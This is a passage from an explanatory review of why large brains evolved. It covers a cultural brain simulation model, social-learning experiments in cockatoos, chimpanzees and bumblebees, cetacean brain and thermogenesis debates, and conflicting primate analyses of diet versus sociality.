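Here ζ is how efficiently animals learn by themselves, and τ is copying fidelity, the share of another animal's knowledge that a copier picks up. The amounts learned vary randomly around these averages, so a copier occasionally ends up knowing more than the animal it copied. The young first learn alone or from their parent. Some then learn again, alone or from other adults, and a preference for adults that know a lot can evolve.

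Next, some animals die before they can breed. The Muthukrishna and colleagues manuscript gives the death rate as

death rate = (b² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λ × a/b)

The part in brackets is the maximum death rate, which applies to an animal that knows nothing. It represents the survival disadvantage of a large brain. λ sets how strongly knowledge improves survival, and it is high where a little skill gives access to a lot of food.

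Take an animal with a brain of size 50, so its maximum death rate is 2,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25. Suppose ζ is 0.5, τ is 0.9 and λ is 1.

| How the animal learned | Knowledge (a) | Share of brain filled (a/b) | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Alone | 25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| From an adult that knows 20 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| From an adult that knows 40 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

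Copying an adult is safer than learning alone if the adult is well informed, but riskier if it isn't. With these values, an adult has to know at least about 28 to be worth copying.

The equation also implies that survival alone could never favour a larger brain, because knowledge reduces the survival penalty for a large brain without turning it into an advantage. An animal with a half-filled brain of size 25 has a death rate of 0.04, about a quarter of the rate for a half-filled brain of size 50. Large brains can still spread in the model because knowledge also affects births. Animals that know more than their group's average have more offspring, and groups whose members know more can support more animals. A group has room for 260 members when their average knowledge is 25, and 370 when it is 36.

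The simulations began with 50 groups of ten animals. All the animals had brains of size 1 and always learned on their own. One animal in ten moved to another group each generation. The team ran each combination of settings five times, for 200,000 generations, and treated the population at the end of each run as a kind of species.

### Three ways to evolve a large brain

Under most settings, the animals kept learning mainly on their own. Unexpectedly for the team, some of these populations still evolved large brains when knowledge was beneficial enough in their environment. Basava and colleagues later called this the asocial brain hypothesis and used it to make predictions about cephalopods.

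Other populations came to depend mainly on copying, which requires high copying fidelity compared with the ability to learn alone, as well as something worth copying. When simulations started with animals that always copied but knew nothing, solitary learners soon took over, and copying became useful again only after the solitary learners had built up a stock of knowledge. In a simpler version of the model, solved with algebra, copiers evolve larger brains than solitary learners under otherwise equal conditions. This follows from the model rather than being assumed, because copying takes over only where it gives a brain of a given size more knowledge than solitary learning does, and a brain with more knowledge offsets more of the disadvantage of its size.

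The simulated species showed different correlations depending on how they learned.

| Correlation of brain size with | Mostly solitary learners | Mostly social learners |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Amount of social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Length of extended youth | −0.53 | 0.17 |

This might explain why brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in some other mammals that learn less from each other. A larger group has more knowledge to copy, but this only helps animals that learn from others. Richer environments in the model also increased brain size and copying, so the food supply could partly explain a link between sociality and brain growth.

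The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. To imitate field records, the team multiplied each species' reliance on social learning by its group size. Among social learners, the product had a correlation of 0.98 with group size, so the two values of 0.72 are nearly the same finding. "Extended youth" is the probability of a second round of copying, which solitary learners, by definition, rarely have. The primate correlations were already known when the team built the model, so reproducing them is weaker support than a successful prediction, even though the team did not tune the settings to fit them.

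The third outcome is runaway cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations until no animal could acquire it alone. The team counted a population as reaching this point if an average member had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge by itself. Having more knowledge to learn then favoured larger brains and better choices about whom to copy, which let knowledge grow further.

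Few settings led to this outcome. If the animals started as solitary learners, they had to copy with close to 100% fidelity. If they all copied from the start, about 85% was enough. Solitary learning had to be good enough to create knowledge worth copying, but not so good that copying had no advantage. Knowledge also had to improve survival considerably.

Competition over breeding also mattered. The most favourable level was surprisingly mild, where an animal that knew ten units more than its group's average could expect about 5% more offspring than an average member. With much stronger competition, large-brained solitary learners quickly took over. This left too little variation for copying to spread, and many of these populations died out.

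Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that these demands explain why many animals learn socially but only humans depend so heavily on accumulated culture. But the team chose the range of settings, so the number of settings that produce an outcome is a poor guide to how rare that outcome is in nature. The finding that early copiers depend on effective solitary learners is more informative, because it suggests that the human path began with innovative ancestors, perhaps about as inventive as today's chimpanzees.

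Markov and Markov's model also produced runaway growth, although it represents knowledge differently. Its animals start with no memory capacity but can evolve enough to store separate skills, which take up different amounts of memory. Some skills make a group better at hunting, and others are tricks for taking a larger share of the catch. Runaway growth was more likely when animals could learn both kinds. Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose presented an earlier simulation as a model of Machiavellian intelligence, but Markov and Markov point out that it also models culture, because its males learn from other males how to compete for mates. After a long period of little change, the males' memory, learning ability and stock of tricks all increase rapidly. The social and cultural hypotheses therefore overlap wherever animals learn from others how to outwit rivals.

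### What the model takes for granted

The 2018 model assumes that brains use a lot of resources, that larger brains hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps animals survive and breed. These assumptions are reasonable, but brains in the simulation do nothing except hold knowledge. The results therefore show that storing knowledge could have led to larger brains, but they cannot show that it mattered more than tracking allies or controlling skilled hand movements.

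The model assumes that a larger brain also makes every animal better at learning alone, even if the brain grew because of copying. The cultural intelligence hypothesis depends most on this link. *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence? (2017)* raises the opposite possibility, that animals able to copy have less need to explore and think for themselves. If so, a tradition could protect slow learners from selection, because they would get the same food as the inventor.

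In the model, a larger brain lets an animal store more of what it copies, but not copy more accurately. Knowledge never goes out of date, as it would in a changing environment. The model also treats knowledge as a single quantity, so nothing in it corresponds to planning or causal reasoning. At most, it explains why brains grew, but not which abilities grew with them.

Another objection is that animals need contact with others to learn from them, but group life has considerable drawbacks, especially for primates. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* asks why animals would accept those drawbacks, as well as those of a large brain, just to exchange information. One answer is that groups may have first formed for protection against predators, with social learning as a later benefit.

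The same paper cites Stuart Altmann's study of young female baboons, in which foraging skill at about one year old predicted lifetime breeding success. Baboons are weaned at about that age, so the important skills seem to develop before most of the contact with groupmates that the hypothesis relies on. This is evidence against the wider group being the main source of skill, but weaker evidence against social learning, because an unweaned baboon spends its days beside its mother, an experienced forager. Copying a parent is also the first kind of social learning in the 2018 model.

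### Social learning and brain size in primates

The main comparative evidence comes from counts of published reports, like those used to study innovation. In 2002, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland counted reports of primates learning from one another and compared the counts with brain size. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the correlation was 0.69, but only 0.36 after correction for shared ancestry. The correction reduces the variation explained from about 48% to about 13%, which leaves a real but modest association.

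*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how Sally Street and her colleagues repeated the analysis in 2017 with newer methods and databases covering 184 species. Species with more reported social learning had larger brains, lived longer and formed larger groups. The link with long life fits the hypothesis well, because an animal that lives longer has more time to use what it learned when young, and its offspring have more time to learn from it.

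These counts have the same weaknesses as innovation counts, and in the wild it is also hard to tell whether an animal copied a habit or discovered it alone. Social learning tends to rise together with tool use, innovation and deception. One would expect this if social and individual learning improve together, as the cultural hypothesis requires, but equally if some other pressure had produced general intelligence, which clever animals then used to learn from each other.

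Orangutans permit a more direct test, because Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than their close relatives on Borneo. If chances to learn from others select for intelligence, the Sumatran species should have become better at solving problems even without being shown how. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems and holding back impulses, and they explored objects more cautiously and less roughly.

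This is the best evidence here that a history of learning from others improves individual ability, because the two species had much the same company in the zoos. But it is only one comparison, between species that differ in more than sociability. Sumatran forests produce more fruit, which could have supported larger brains or changed what the animals had to learn. Handling objects more calmly might also raise scores without better reasoning.

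### Skills that spread through a population

The bin-opening cockatoos of Sydney show that wild animals learn valuable things from each other, which correlations across species do not show. In 2021 Barbara Klump, Lucy Aplin and their colleagues reported a survey that asked residents across the region whether they had seen the birds lift the lids of household bins. People had seen it in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by the end of 2019. The habit reached nearby suburbs before distant ones, as it should if birds copy their neighbours. If many birds had invented it independently, its spread should have been more scattered.

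To open a bin, the bird prises up the lid, holds it, walks along the rim and flips the lid over. The exact technique differed between areas, and more so between areas further apart, which suggests local traditions. The study is good evidence that a parrot population can acquire a new food source through social learning within two years, but it did not measure whether bin openers raise more young. Only about one in ten of the marked birds could open a bin, and many others ate from bins that a skilled bird had opened. Selection for learning is weaker where animals can share the food without learning the skill.

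Each cockatoo might also have worked out the technique alone, given enough time. The same doubt arises in a long dispute over whether great apes have human-like culture. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes how researchers who study captive apes came to be seen as opponents of the idea, and those who study wild apes as supporters. Critics accept that apes influence each other, but argue that this mostly prompts an ape to rediscover what it could have invented alone. If they are right, social learning saves apes time but doesn't let them build on what earlier generations knew.

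Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues tested this in 2024 with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They set up boxes that released peanuts if a chimpanzee picked up a wooden ball, pulled and held a drawer open, put the ball inside and closed it. In three months, none managed this. The team then trained one animal in each of the two groups and put the boxes back. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to open them.

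In the terms of the 2018 model, some chimpanzees learned the whole skill by copying after solitary learning had produced none of it. The experiment does not prove that a chimpanzee could never invent the skill, because three months is short compared with the years that young chimpanzees need to learn nut-cracking. Humans also invented the skill that the chimpanzees copied. But the experiment is strong evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill that many of them had failed to discover despite ample opportunity.

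### Bumblebees and the size of the brain

This does not require a large brain. Also in 2024, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and their colleagues reported a similar experiment with bumblebees, whose brains have at most about a million neurons. To reach sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees in untrained colonies had access to the boxes for up to 24 days, and none solved the problem. The team could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. But 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator learned both steps without ever receiving the extra reward.

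Copying can make a hard problem easy, even for an animal without much intelligence. Suppose watching others draws an animal's attention to the right objects, so that it tries only three actions at each step instead of ten. By Lind and Jon-And's formula, it then needs 3⁵ = 243 random attempts to find a five-step solution, instead of 10⁵ = 100,000. A bee attracted to the spot where another bee is feeding may gain a similar advantage without understanding what the other bee is doing.

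The result shows that an animal does not need a large brain to learn from others what it could not invent itself. This also makes the chimpanzee experiment weaker evidence about intelligence, since passing such a test does not require an ape's brain.

The bee result is compatible with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which concerns how much an animal gains from learning many skills over a long life. The bees learned one skill with two steps. In the 2018 model, a small brain can copy as accurately as a large one but stores less, so larger brains should evolve only where animals have much to learn and time to use it. Bumblebees have little of either. Most live for a few weeks, and in temperate climates the colony dies at the end of the season and only young queens survive the winter. A young orangutan, by contrast, spends years with its mother and may use what it learns for decades.

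## Whales and dolphins as a test case

A link between group life and brain size in primates is hard to interpret, because most primates also live in forests, eat fruit and have skilled hands. Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) have none of these traits, but some have enormous brains. A sperm whale's weighs almost 8 kilograms. If brain size is linked to social life in cetaceans too, then forests, fruit and hands cannot fully explain the link. In Scientific American's *Cetaceans' Big Brains Are Linked to Their Rich Social Life*, Michael Muthukrishna, one of the researchers behind the cultural brain model, calls cetaceans a useful "control group" for ideas about human evolution.

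Cetaceans also differ enough from one another to be worth comparing. Baleen whales, unlike toothed whales such as dolphins, filter their food from the water, and some of the largest are fairly solitary. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, note that some baleen whales have among the lowest EQs of any mammal, while the highest cetacean EQs are second only to those of humans and their extinct relatives.

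### Alliances and traditions at sea

Male bottlenose dolphins use alliances, and alliances of alliances, to control access to females. Marino and colleagues report that individuals may also switch sides depending on the situation. A male therefore has to know who is likely to side with him in a particular dispute, because an ally in one may be an opponent in another.

Some bottlenose dolphins hunt with sponges on their snouts, and they seem to learn this from one another. This shows that an animal can use tools without hands, although chimpanzees use a much wider range of tools.

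Killer whales have hunting traditions. Some populations eat fish and others hunt seals, and mothers appear to teach their calves to catch seals on beaches. In the eastern North Pacific, populations also differ in their calls, social habits and play. Genetic differences might contribute to some of these differences, but a calf still has a great deal to learn from its group.

Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas, and different groups have different dialects. Groups with different dialects can use the same waters, so local conditions alone do not explain the differences. Sperm whales also cooperate to protect their calves from killer whales by arranging themselves in a rosette.

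### Group size and social behaviour across species

In *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) compared such behaviour across cetaceans. They sorted 90 species into three categories by average group size, using a statistical method that groups similar values and giving more weight to averages based on many sightings. Species in the first category usually travel alone or gather briefly, for example at a food source. Those in the second live in mid-sized groups, and those in the third form "mega-pods" of more than 50 animals.

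The main comparisons with brain size covered 46 species. Brain size did not rise steadily with group size, so the team fitted a curve:

log(brain size) = a + b × log(body size) + c × log(group size) + d × (log(group size))²

The estimate for c was positive and the estimate for d negative, so brain size first rises with group size and then falls. The three categories showed a similar pattern. This table converts the team's logarithmic estimates into brain sizes for animals of equal body size, with the least social category set at 100.

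| Usual grouping | Estimated brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alone or in temporary gatherings | 100 | |
| Mid-sized groups | 135 | 95 to 191 |
| Mega-pods | 112 | 78 to 162 |

The intervals are wide and both include 100, so the table alone is weak evidence for any particular difference. The curve is better supported. Fox and colleagues think that mid-sized groups are the most demanding because their members can recognise one another and interact regularly. A mega-pod may be more like a school of squid, where an animal can follow the crowd without knowing its neighbours. But they defined the categories by group size alone, so the analysis did not directly measure how stable or personal the relationships were.

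The team also searched the literature for eight kinds of social behaviour: alliances, care for others, cooperation with other species, group hunting, defence, play, social learning and complex calls. A species got a point for each distinct behaviour, up to three of each kind, so that one much-studied habit could not dominate its score. All the kinds except defence tended to occur together, and the team combined these seven into a "social repertoire" score, which they corrected for the number of papers on each species.

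Species with larger brains for their body size had higher scores, as did species in mid-sized groups. Larger-brained species also ate more kinds of prey and lived across a wider range of latitudes, though the evidence for the latitude link was weaker. A statistical comparison of possible causal paths favoured one in which group size affects brain size, which in turn affects social repertoire and diet. The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton warns in Scientific American against inferring causes from the correlation.

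The results also depend on how one measures brain size. In the paper's supplement, the link with group size disappears when the measure is EQ, and the link with social repertoire disappears when it is brain mass uncorrected for body size. Fox and colleagues have reason to distrust EQ, because the usual formula does not fit the curve relating brain size to body size in cetaceans. But when they put all the predictors into one model, social repertoire no longer had a clear association with brain size.

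Gaps in the records are a more basic problem. Researchers have seen some of the behaviours only once, and the reports mix wild and captive animals. Species with no recorded social behaviour scored zero if there were at least 50 papers on them, and were otherwise left out of this part of the analysis. Many beaked whales feed in deep water and are so rarely seen that the World Economic Forum's *Whale brains can teach us about our own social structures* (2017) describes their behaviour and relationships as almost unknown. If the missing species include a few with large brains and simple societies, or small brains and complex societies, they could change the pattern.

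### Diet, diving and the parts of the brain

Muller and Montgomery (2019), in *Co-evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans*, used the same social data but looked at the sizes of two parts of the brain, the cerebrum (which includes the cortex) and the cerebellum, in 17 species. Relative to the rest of the brain, neither part was larger in species with bigger groups or a wider social repertoire, but both were larger in species that ate more kinds of prey. These results fit an ecological explanation better than a social one.

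This does not refute the earlier result. Muller and Montgomery had far fewer species and tested only for a straight-line relationship, whereas Fox's team found a curve for group size. Muller and Montgomery also tested seven traits, so the link with diet could be due to chance. But they could not reproduce the link between whole-brain size and social repertoire in their smaller sample either, which suggests that this link depends on which species are included.

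Diving may also influence brain size. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, compared a killer whale with a Cuvier's beaked whale, which has a similar body size. The killer whale's brain weighed 6,215 grams and the beaked whale's 2,004. Cuvier's beaked whales can stay underwater for more than two hours, over twelve times as long as killer whales. Brain tissue uses a lot of oxygen, so long dives may favour smaller brains whatever the animal's social life. Muller and Montgomery found no general link between dive time and the size of the cerebrum or cerebellum, but their sample was again small.

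Cetaceans therefore provide evidence outside primates of a correlation between social life and brain size, one that eating fruit or living in forests cannot explain. They do not show that social life enlarged the brain, and diet remains a plausible alternative. The timing of brain expansion complicates both explanations. Muller and Montgomery found that the cerebrum and cerebellum expanded fastest before the ancestors of today's toothed and baleen whales separated. Social differences among living species may help explain later changes in brain size, but they provide little evidence about why that early expansion began.

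### Brains that produce heat

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that cetacean brains grew because of cold water, not because whales needed more intelligence. Mammalian neurons work best at 36 to 37 °C and are much less active at 33 °C. The brain has no muscles to warm it by shivering, so its own cells have to supply heat. In Manger's account, the oceans cooled about 32 million years ago, and cetaceans evolved larger brains that were better able to keep themselves warm.

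In *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* (2021), Manger, Patzke and colleagues looked for the cellular mechanisms this would require. Cells normally use the energy in food to make a chemical fuel. Uncoupling proteins, or UCPs, divert some of that energy into heat, as they do in brown fat. Noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, can activate them. The team stained tissue from five cetacean brains and from the brains of eleven even-toed hoofed mammals, the closest land relatives of whales. They examined neurons and glia, the cells that support neurons.

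| Average measurement | Cetaceans | Hoofed mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical neurons with UCP1 | 90% | 35% |
| Glia in the cortex with UCP4 | 36% | none detected |
| Glia in the white matter below it with UCP4 | 56% | none detected |
| Noradrenaline release sites per cubic millimetre of cortex | 12,675 | 8,980 |

Some supporting evidence comes from sleep. Cetaceans sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the sleeping half cools as its noradrenaline system becomes less active.

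Manger and colleagues also argue that the cetacean brain is poorly built for complex thought. Its cortex is thin and fairly uniform, with sparse neurons, and it lacks layer IV, which receives much of the incoming sensory information in primates. The prefrontal region, the hippocampus and the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain are all small. They add that cetaceans do not outperform other mammals in behavioural tests.

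The protein measurements are good evidence that these cetaceans differ from their relatives on land, but the team did not measure how much heat the brains produced. They acknowledge that the proteins' role in warming the brain is not settled. Some genetic studies have reported that the gene for UCP1 is disabled in several cetacean species, although Manger's team argues that it may still work in an altered form. Even if the proteins do produce heat, they could have evolved to warm a brain that was already large.

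Manger's explanation of the growth itself also has a gap. A newborn cetacean must weigh more than about 6 kilograms to avoid dying of cold, so its mother has to be large, and large mammals tend to have large brains. That could explain a heavy brain but not one that is large for the body. For relative brain size, Manger relies on its correlation with the range of water temperatures a species lives in. Fox's team treated a similar link with latitude as a sign of flexible behaviour, so this evidence fits either account.

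### Behaviour, fossils and cell counts

In a 2007 reply to Manger, Marino and colleagues argued that toothed whales became smaller as the oceans cooled, although cold normally favours larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly. They also found a high ratio of glia to neurons unsurprising, since large mammalian brains generally have one, partly because they need more glia to insulate the long fibres that connect distant regions. The missing layer IV could mean that cetacean brains are wired differently without being less capable.

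The critics' strongest evidence against Manger's view of cetacean intelligence is behavioural. In one experiment in Honolulu, two bottlenose dolphins could see each other but not each other's trainers. One performed an action, sometimes of its own choosing, and the other copied it if its trainer gave the signal for "mimic". Dolphins copied new actions as well as familiar ones, and could imitate a person by using their tail in place of a leg. Other dolphins learned to follow artificial languages of gestures or sounds, including some of their grammar, and two used a mirror to inspect marks on their own bodies.

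These abilities are hard to reconcile with the idea that dolphin brains do little beyond keeping warm and managing basic functions. But they do not show why the brains evolved, because a brain that grew for one reason could later serve another. Most of the cognition experiments used bottlenose dolphins, while Manger's protein measurements came from harbour porpoises, minke whales and a humpback whale. Neither side has shown that its findings apply to cetaceans in general.

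Fossils create problems for both. Waugh and Thewissen noticed that earlier researchers had used different methods to estimate the body mass of older and younger fossils, which could create a false jump in relative brain size. Using one method throughout, based on the width of the joint between skull and neck, they found an increase about 5 million years before the cooling, but no significant increase when toothed whales originated. These results count against cooling as the original cause, but they also weaken Marino's argument, which assumed that relative brain size rose sharply in early toothed whales as their bodies shrank. However, the sample included only seven whales from before the cooling.

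Newer cell counts also raise problems for both sides. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, broke down half of a whale's brain into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. They estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion and a fifth of the human figure. Earlier researchers had counted at most 215 neurons per brain under a microscope and scaled up. Neuron density varies across the cortex, so estimates from small samples can be badly wrong.

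The brain also had about 173 billion other cells, most of them presumably glia, as expected for a mammal brain of this mass. This is evidence against the idea that whales evolved extra glia to produce heat, though existing glia could still have come to produce it. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Manger, still regard heat production as a possible reason for brain growth.

The low neuron count weakens the case for placing whales just below humans in intelligence. If cortical neurons are a good guide, the minke whale's 3.2 billion put it between monkeys and great apes. That count doesn't rule out flexible behaviour, since ravens have fewer than half as many comparable neurons. It also comes from one baleen whale, and dolphins may differ. For killer whales, the team's formula predicts 4.7 billion cortical neurons, whereas Ridgway and colleagues concluded that they have more than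 humans do. Ridgway's team sampled only a few sites in the cortex, which makes their total less reliable, but the question remains open because nobody has yet applied the newer method to a killer whale's brain.

### Large brains and shorter lives

Cetaceans are also a difficult case for the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which predicts that larger-brained species live longer. *Large-brained mammals live longer* reports this pattern across 493 mammal species. But in *Phylogenetically controlled life history trait meta-analysis in cetaceans*, Groot, Constantine and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in cetaceans after accounting for shared ancestry.

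Body size may be part of the reason. Maximum lifespans range from 18 years in Fraser's dolphin to 110 in the blue whale, according to *Life Expectancy in Marine Mammals Is Unrelated to Telomere Length*, and larger cetaceans generally live longer. Baleen whales have very large bodies, long lives and small brains for their size, which could help produce a negative link between relative brain size and lifespan even if a larger brain doesn't shorten life.

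Groot and colleagues suggest that cetaceans may instead resemble some social carnivores, in which adults help care for young that are not their own. Sperm whales, for example, look after one another's calves. This help could compensate for slow development by keeping more calves alive, so mothers would not need especially long lives. Song and van Schaik found that young primates survive better in larger-brained species, but we cannot tell from a correlation with lifespan whether the same is true of whales.

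## Testing the explanations against one another

Researchers have tested these explanations against one another most often in primates. They usually put measures of diet and social life into one equation and see which predicts brain size. Over thirty years this has produced contradictory answers, and some researchers now doubt that such comparisons can settle the matter.

### Group size and diet in primates

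In 1992 Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera, or groups of closely related species, and fitted the line

log(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(neocortex ratio)

With base-10 logarithms, Dunbar's equation predicts groups of about 13 animals for a neocortex ratio of 2 and about 51 for a ratio of 3. The ratio accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in group size, and Dunbar's ecological measures did not predict the ratio. The human ratio of 4.1 gives a group of 148, which is the source of "Dunbar's number", the idea that people can maintain about 150 relationships. But the analysis did not correct for shared ancestry.

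Two larger studies reversed the result. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, corrected for ancestry and used whole-brain size. Fruit eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf eaters of the same body size, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, found that brain size was linked to diet, home range size and whether an animal was active by day or night, but that group size had little effect.

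Later studies reconsidered the role of social life. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) measured sociality by how closely members of a species live together as well as by group size. They found evidence that both diet and sociality helped explain brain size in primates. Among 85 carnivores, they found a link between brain size and home range but not sociality, perhaps because few carnivores are social.

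Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected to the statistics behind most earlier results. In its usual form, PGLS relates each species' brain to its present way of life, as if brains adapted at once. But a monkey whose ancestors switched to leaves a million years ago may still have most of a fruit eater's brain. The team therefore let brain size move gradually towards the size that best suits a way of life:

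change in brain size = α × (best size − present size) + effect of changes in body size + random change

Here α is the speed of adaptation, and a lineage takes 0.69 ÷ α to cover half the distance to the best size.

| Study | Sample | Brain measure | What it was linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1992 | 38 genera | Neocortex ratio | Group size |
| DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017 | 144 species | Whole brain | Diet |
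| Powell and colleagues, 2017 | 99 species | Whole brain | Home range, diet, activity period |
| Chambers and colleagues, 2021 | 83 primate species | Whole brain and two of its parts | Diet and sociality |
| Grabowski and colleagues, 2022 | 128 species | Whole brain | Diet, mating system and, slightly, group size |

In the 2022 study, the best model explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Adaptation was so slow that brains would probably need more than 73 million years, the age of the primate family tree, to evolve halfway to their optimal size. The team could therefore estimate only how fast brains tend to grow or shrink under each way of life.

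Two kinds of society illustrate the social effect. In one, several males and females live and mate together. In the other, animals range alone and a male's range overlaps those of several females. Among species that do not live mainly on leaves, the first kind would lead to brains three times as large as those in the second over the full 73 million years. Switching to a diet of mainly leaves within the first kind of society would roughly halve brain size over the same period, though this estimate is much less certain. The social variable that mattered was the mating system, since group size had a slight negative effect.

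The diet effect also differs from the one Katharine Milton proposed. The ancestors of monkeys and apes probably already ate fruit, so brains seem to have shrunk in lineages that took up leaves rather than grown in those that took up fruit. Leaf eaters may have needed the energy for a larger gut, or may no longer have needed the skills for finding fruit. Even this study does not show whether brain size depended on how rich the food was or how hard it was to find.

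The pattern also differed among primate groups. For lemurs, their close relatives and tarsiers, the best model did not include diet. Among monkeys and apes, societies of one male with several females were associated with the fastest brain growth when the model included diet, but with slower growth than societies with several males when it did not.

### Why the answers keep changing

That reversal is an example of a general problem. *Whatever you want* tested every possible combination of six commonly used predictors across 40 primate species, which makes 63 models. It ran them once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex, controlling for body weight each time. Each predictor appeared in 32 models per brain measure. The table shows how often four of the predictors were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 5% of the time.

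| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 models | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Analyses of whole-brain size usually found that eating fruit mattered, while analyses of neocortex size usually found that the number of females in the group did. The results also depended on the choice of data. When the team updated the diet data in the 2017 study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham, the link between fruit and brain size was no longer significant. When they kept that study's predictors but used other brain measurements, group size became significant. They also recalculated Dunbar's number with more data and a correction for ancestry, and got 22 instead of 150. The 95% interval ran from nearly zero to about 310 million, which is too wide to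 support either figure.

Powell and colleagues had found the same instability in their own work. Their results differed between two sets of brain measurements even when the species and predictors were the same. Hooper, Brett and Thornton found that the predictors of brain size also changed with the data in the branch of songbirds that includes crows.

These explanations are hard to test against one another partly because body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. The other predictors can explain only the remaining variation, and they correlate with one another, so adding or dropping one changes the estimates for the rest. Forty species are too few to separate the effects of six such predictors.

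In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) collected 44 published analyses and found that the results differed consistently between brain measures. Social measures were linked to the neocortex ratio in all 6 studies that tested this, but to relative brain size in only 7 of 15. A leaf diet was linked to a small relative brain size in 6 of 7 studies, whereas ecological measures were linked to the neocortex ratio in only 1 of 5. Performance on cognitive tests also followed absolute brain size or the neocortex more closely than relative brain size.

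Shultz and Dunbar conclude that the two camps have been answering different questions. They argue that relative brain size reflects how much of its energy an animal can devote to its brain, which depends on its diet and how fast it grows and breeds, whereas absolute brain size and the neocortex reflect what the brain can do. This would explain much of the conflict, but the evidence for it is weaker than the counts suggest. Many of the 44 analyses reused the same few sets of brain measurements, and researchers may have left non-significant results unpublished. Absolute brain size also rises with body size, so it will correlate with any other trait that large primates tend to share.

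Another objection is that neither measure corresponds to a single ability. DeCasien, Barton and Higham point out in *Understanding the human brain* that visual areas make up more than half of the neocortex in some monkeys and apes. Two visual structures alone account for about 35 to 45% of the differences in relative brain size among primates. A link between eating fruit and brain size might therefore come from selection for spotting and handling fruit. Living in groups can also affect these visual systems, because many primates read each other's faces and gestures. In lineages active by day, larger groups and better diets were both associated with larger visual systems, while in nocturnal lineages both were associated with larger systems for smell.

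Brains can also become large relative to bodies in different ways. Over the course of evolution, human brains grew faster than human bodies, while the bodies of marmosets and their relatives shrank faster than their brains. A regression on relative brain size counts both as cases of a large brain, but selection for small bodies would explain the marmosets' fairly large relative brain size without any selection for intelligence.

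### Causes, constraints and proxies

In *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and Shultz reply that critics of the social brain hypothesis have mistaken a constraint for a cause. If group life favoured larger brains and fruit only supplied the energy for them, both were necessary, in different ways. Testing whether diet or group size better predicts brain size would then wrongly treat them as rival explanations.

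They add that the social hypothesis is also ecological, since primates live in groups mainly for protection from predators. The explanations then differ on whether animals solve problems such as predation individually or as a group.

Dunbar and Shultz also reanalysed the 2017 data of DeCasien, Williams and Higham, who had reported that group size did not significantly predict brain size (p = 0.74). Dunbar and Shultz could not reproduce this result. In their analysis, group size and eating fruit both predicted brain size, with effects of similar strength. They then treated group size as the outcome, because an animal's brain limits how many relationships it can manage, while its group size cannot change the brain size it inherited. In this analysis, brain size predicted group size, but diet did not.

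This second step proves less than they suggest. It shows that diet adds nothing to a prediction of group size once brain size is known. A brain that first grew larger for finding fruit could limit group size today in the same way as one that grew larger for social life, so the result fits both explanations.

Their complaint about proxies, the measurable traits that stand in for a hypothesis, is stronger. Group size is one example. Chimpanzees, orangutans and spider monkeys belong to stable communities but usually travel in small parties, and some data sets record the party for one species and the community for another. An orangutan counted by its party is a nearly solitary animal with a large brain, which is evidence against the social hypothesis, but counted by its community it has many others to keep track of. Even careful counts vary, because a primate group often grows for years and then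 splits in two. Averages from the larger data sets still agree fairly well, with a typical correlation of about 0.76, so noise in the counts alone cannot explain the conflicting results.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, argues that primates fall into several grades, each with its own line relating brain size to group size, and that these lines have the same slope but start at different heights. If apes need larger brains than monkeys do for groups of the same size, one line drawn through both will be too flat and will understate the effect of group size. This is a real risk, but sorting species into grades after seeing the data can also make a weak relationship look strong.

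Dunbar and Shultz also compare the evidence on survival and breeding. In baboons, macaques, wild horses and dolphins, researchers have found that females with good social relationships live longer or raise more young. Dunbar and Shultz know of only one comparable study of foraging skill in primates, Altmann's work on young baboons, which followed six females. Their point is fair for primates, but the chickadee studies provide much better evidence from outside primates. The studies of relationships also mostly measured company rather than intelligence, and baboons with good relationships are not necessarily more intelligent.

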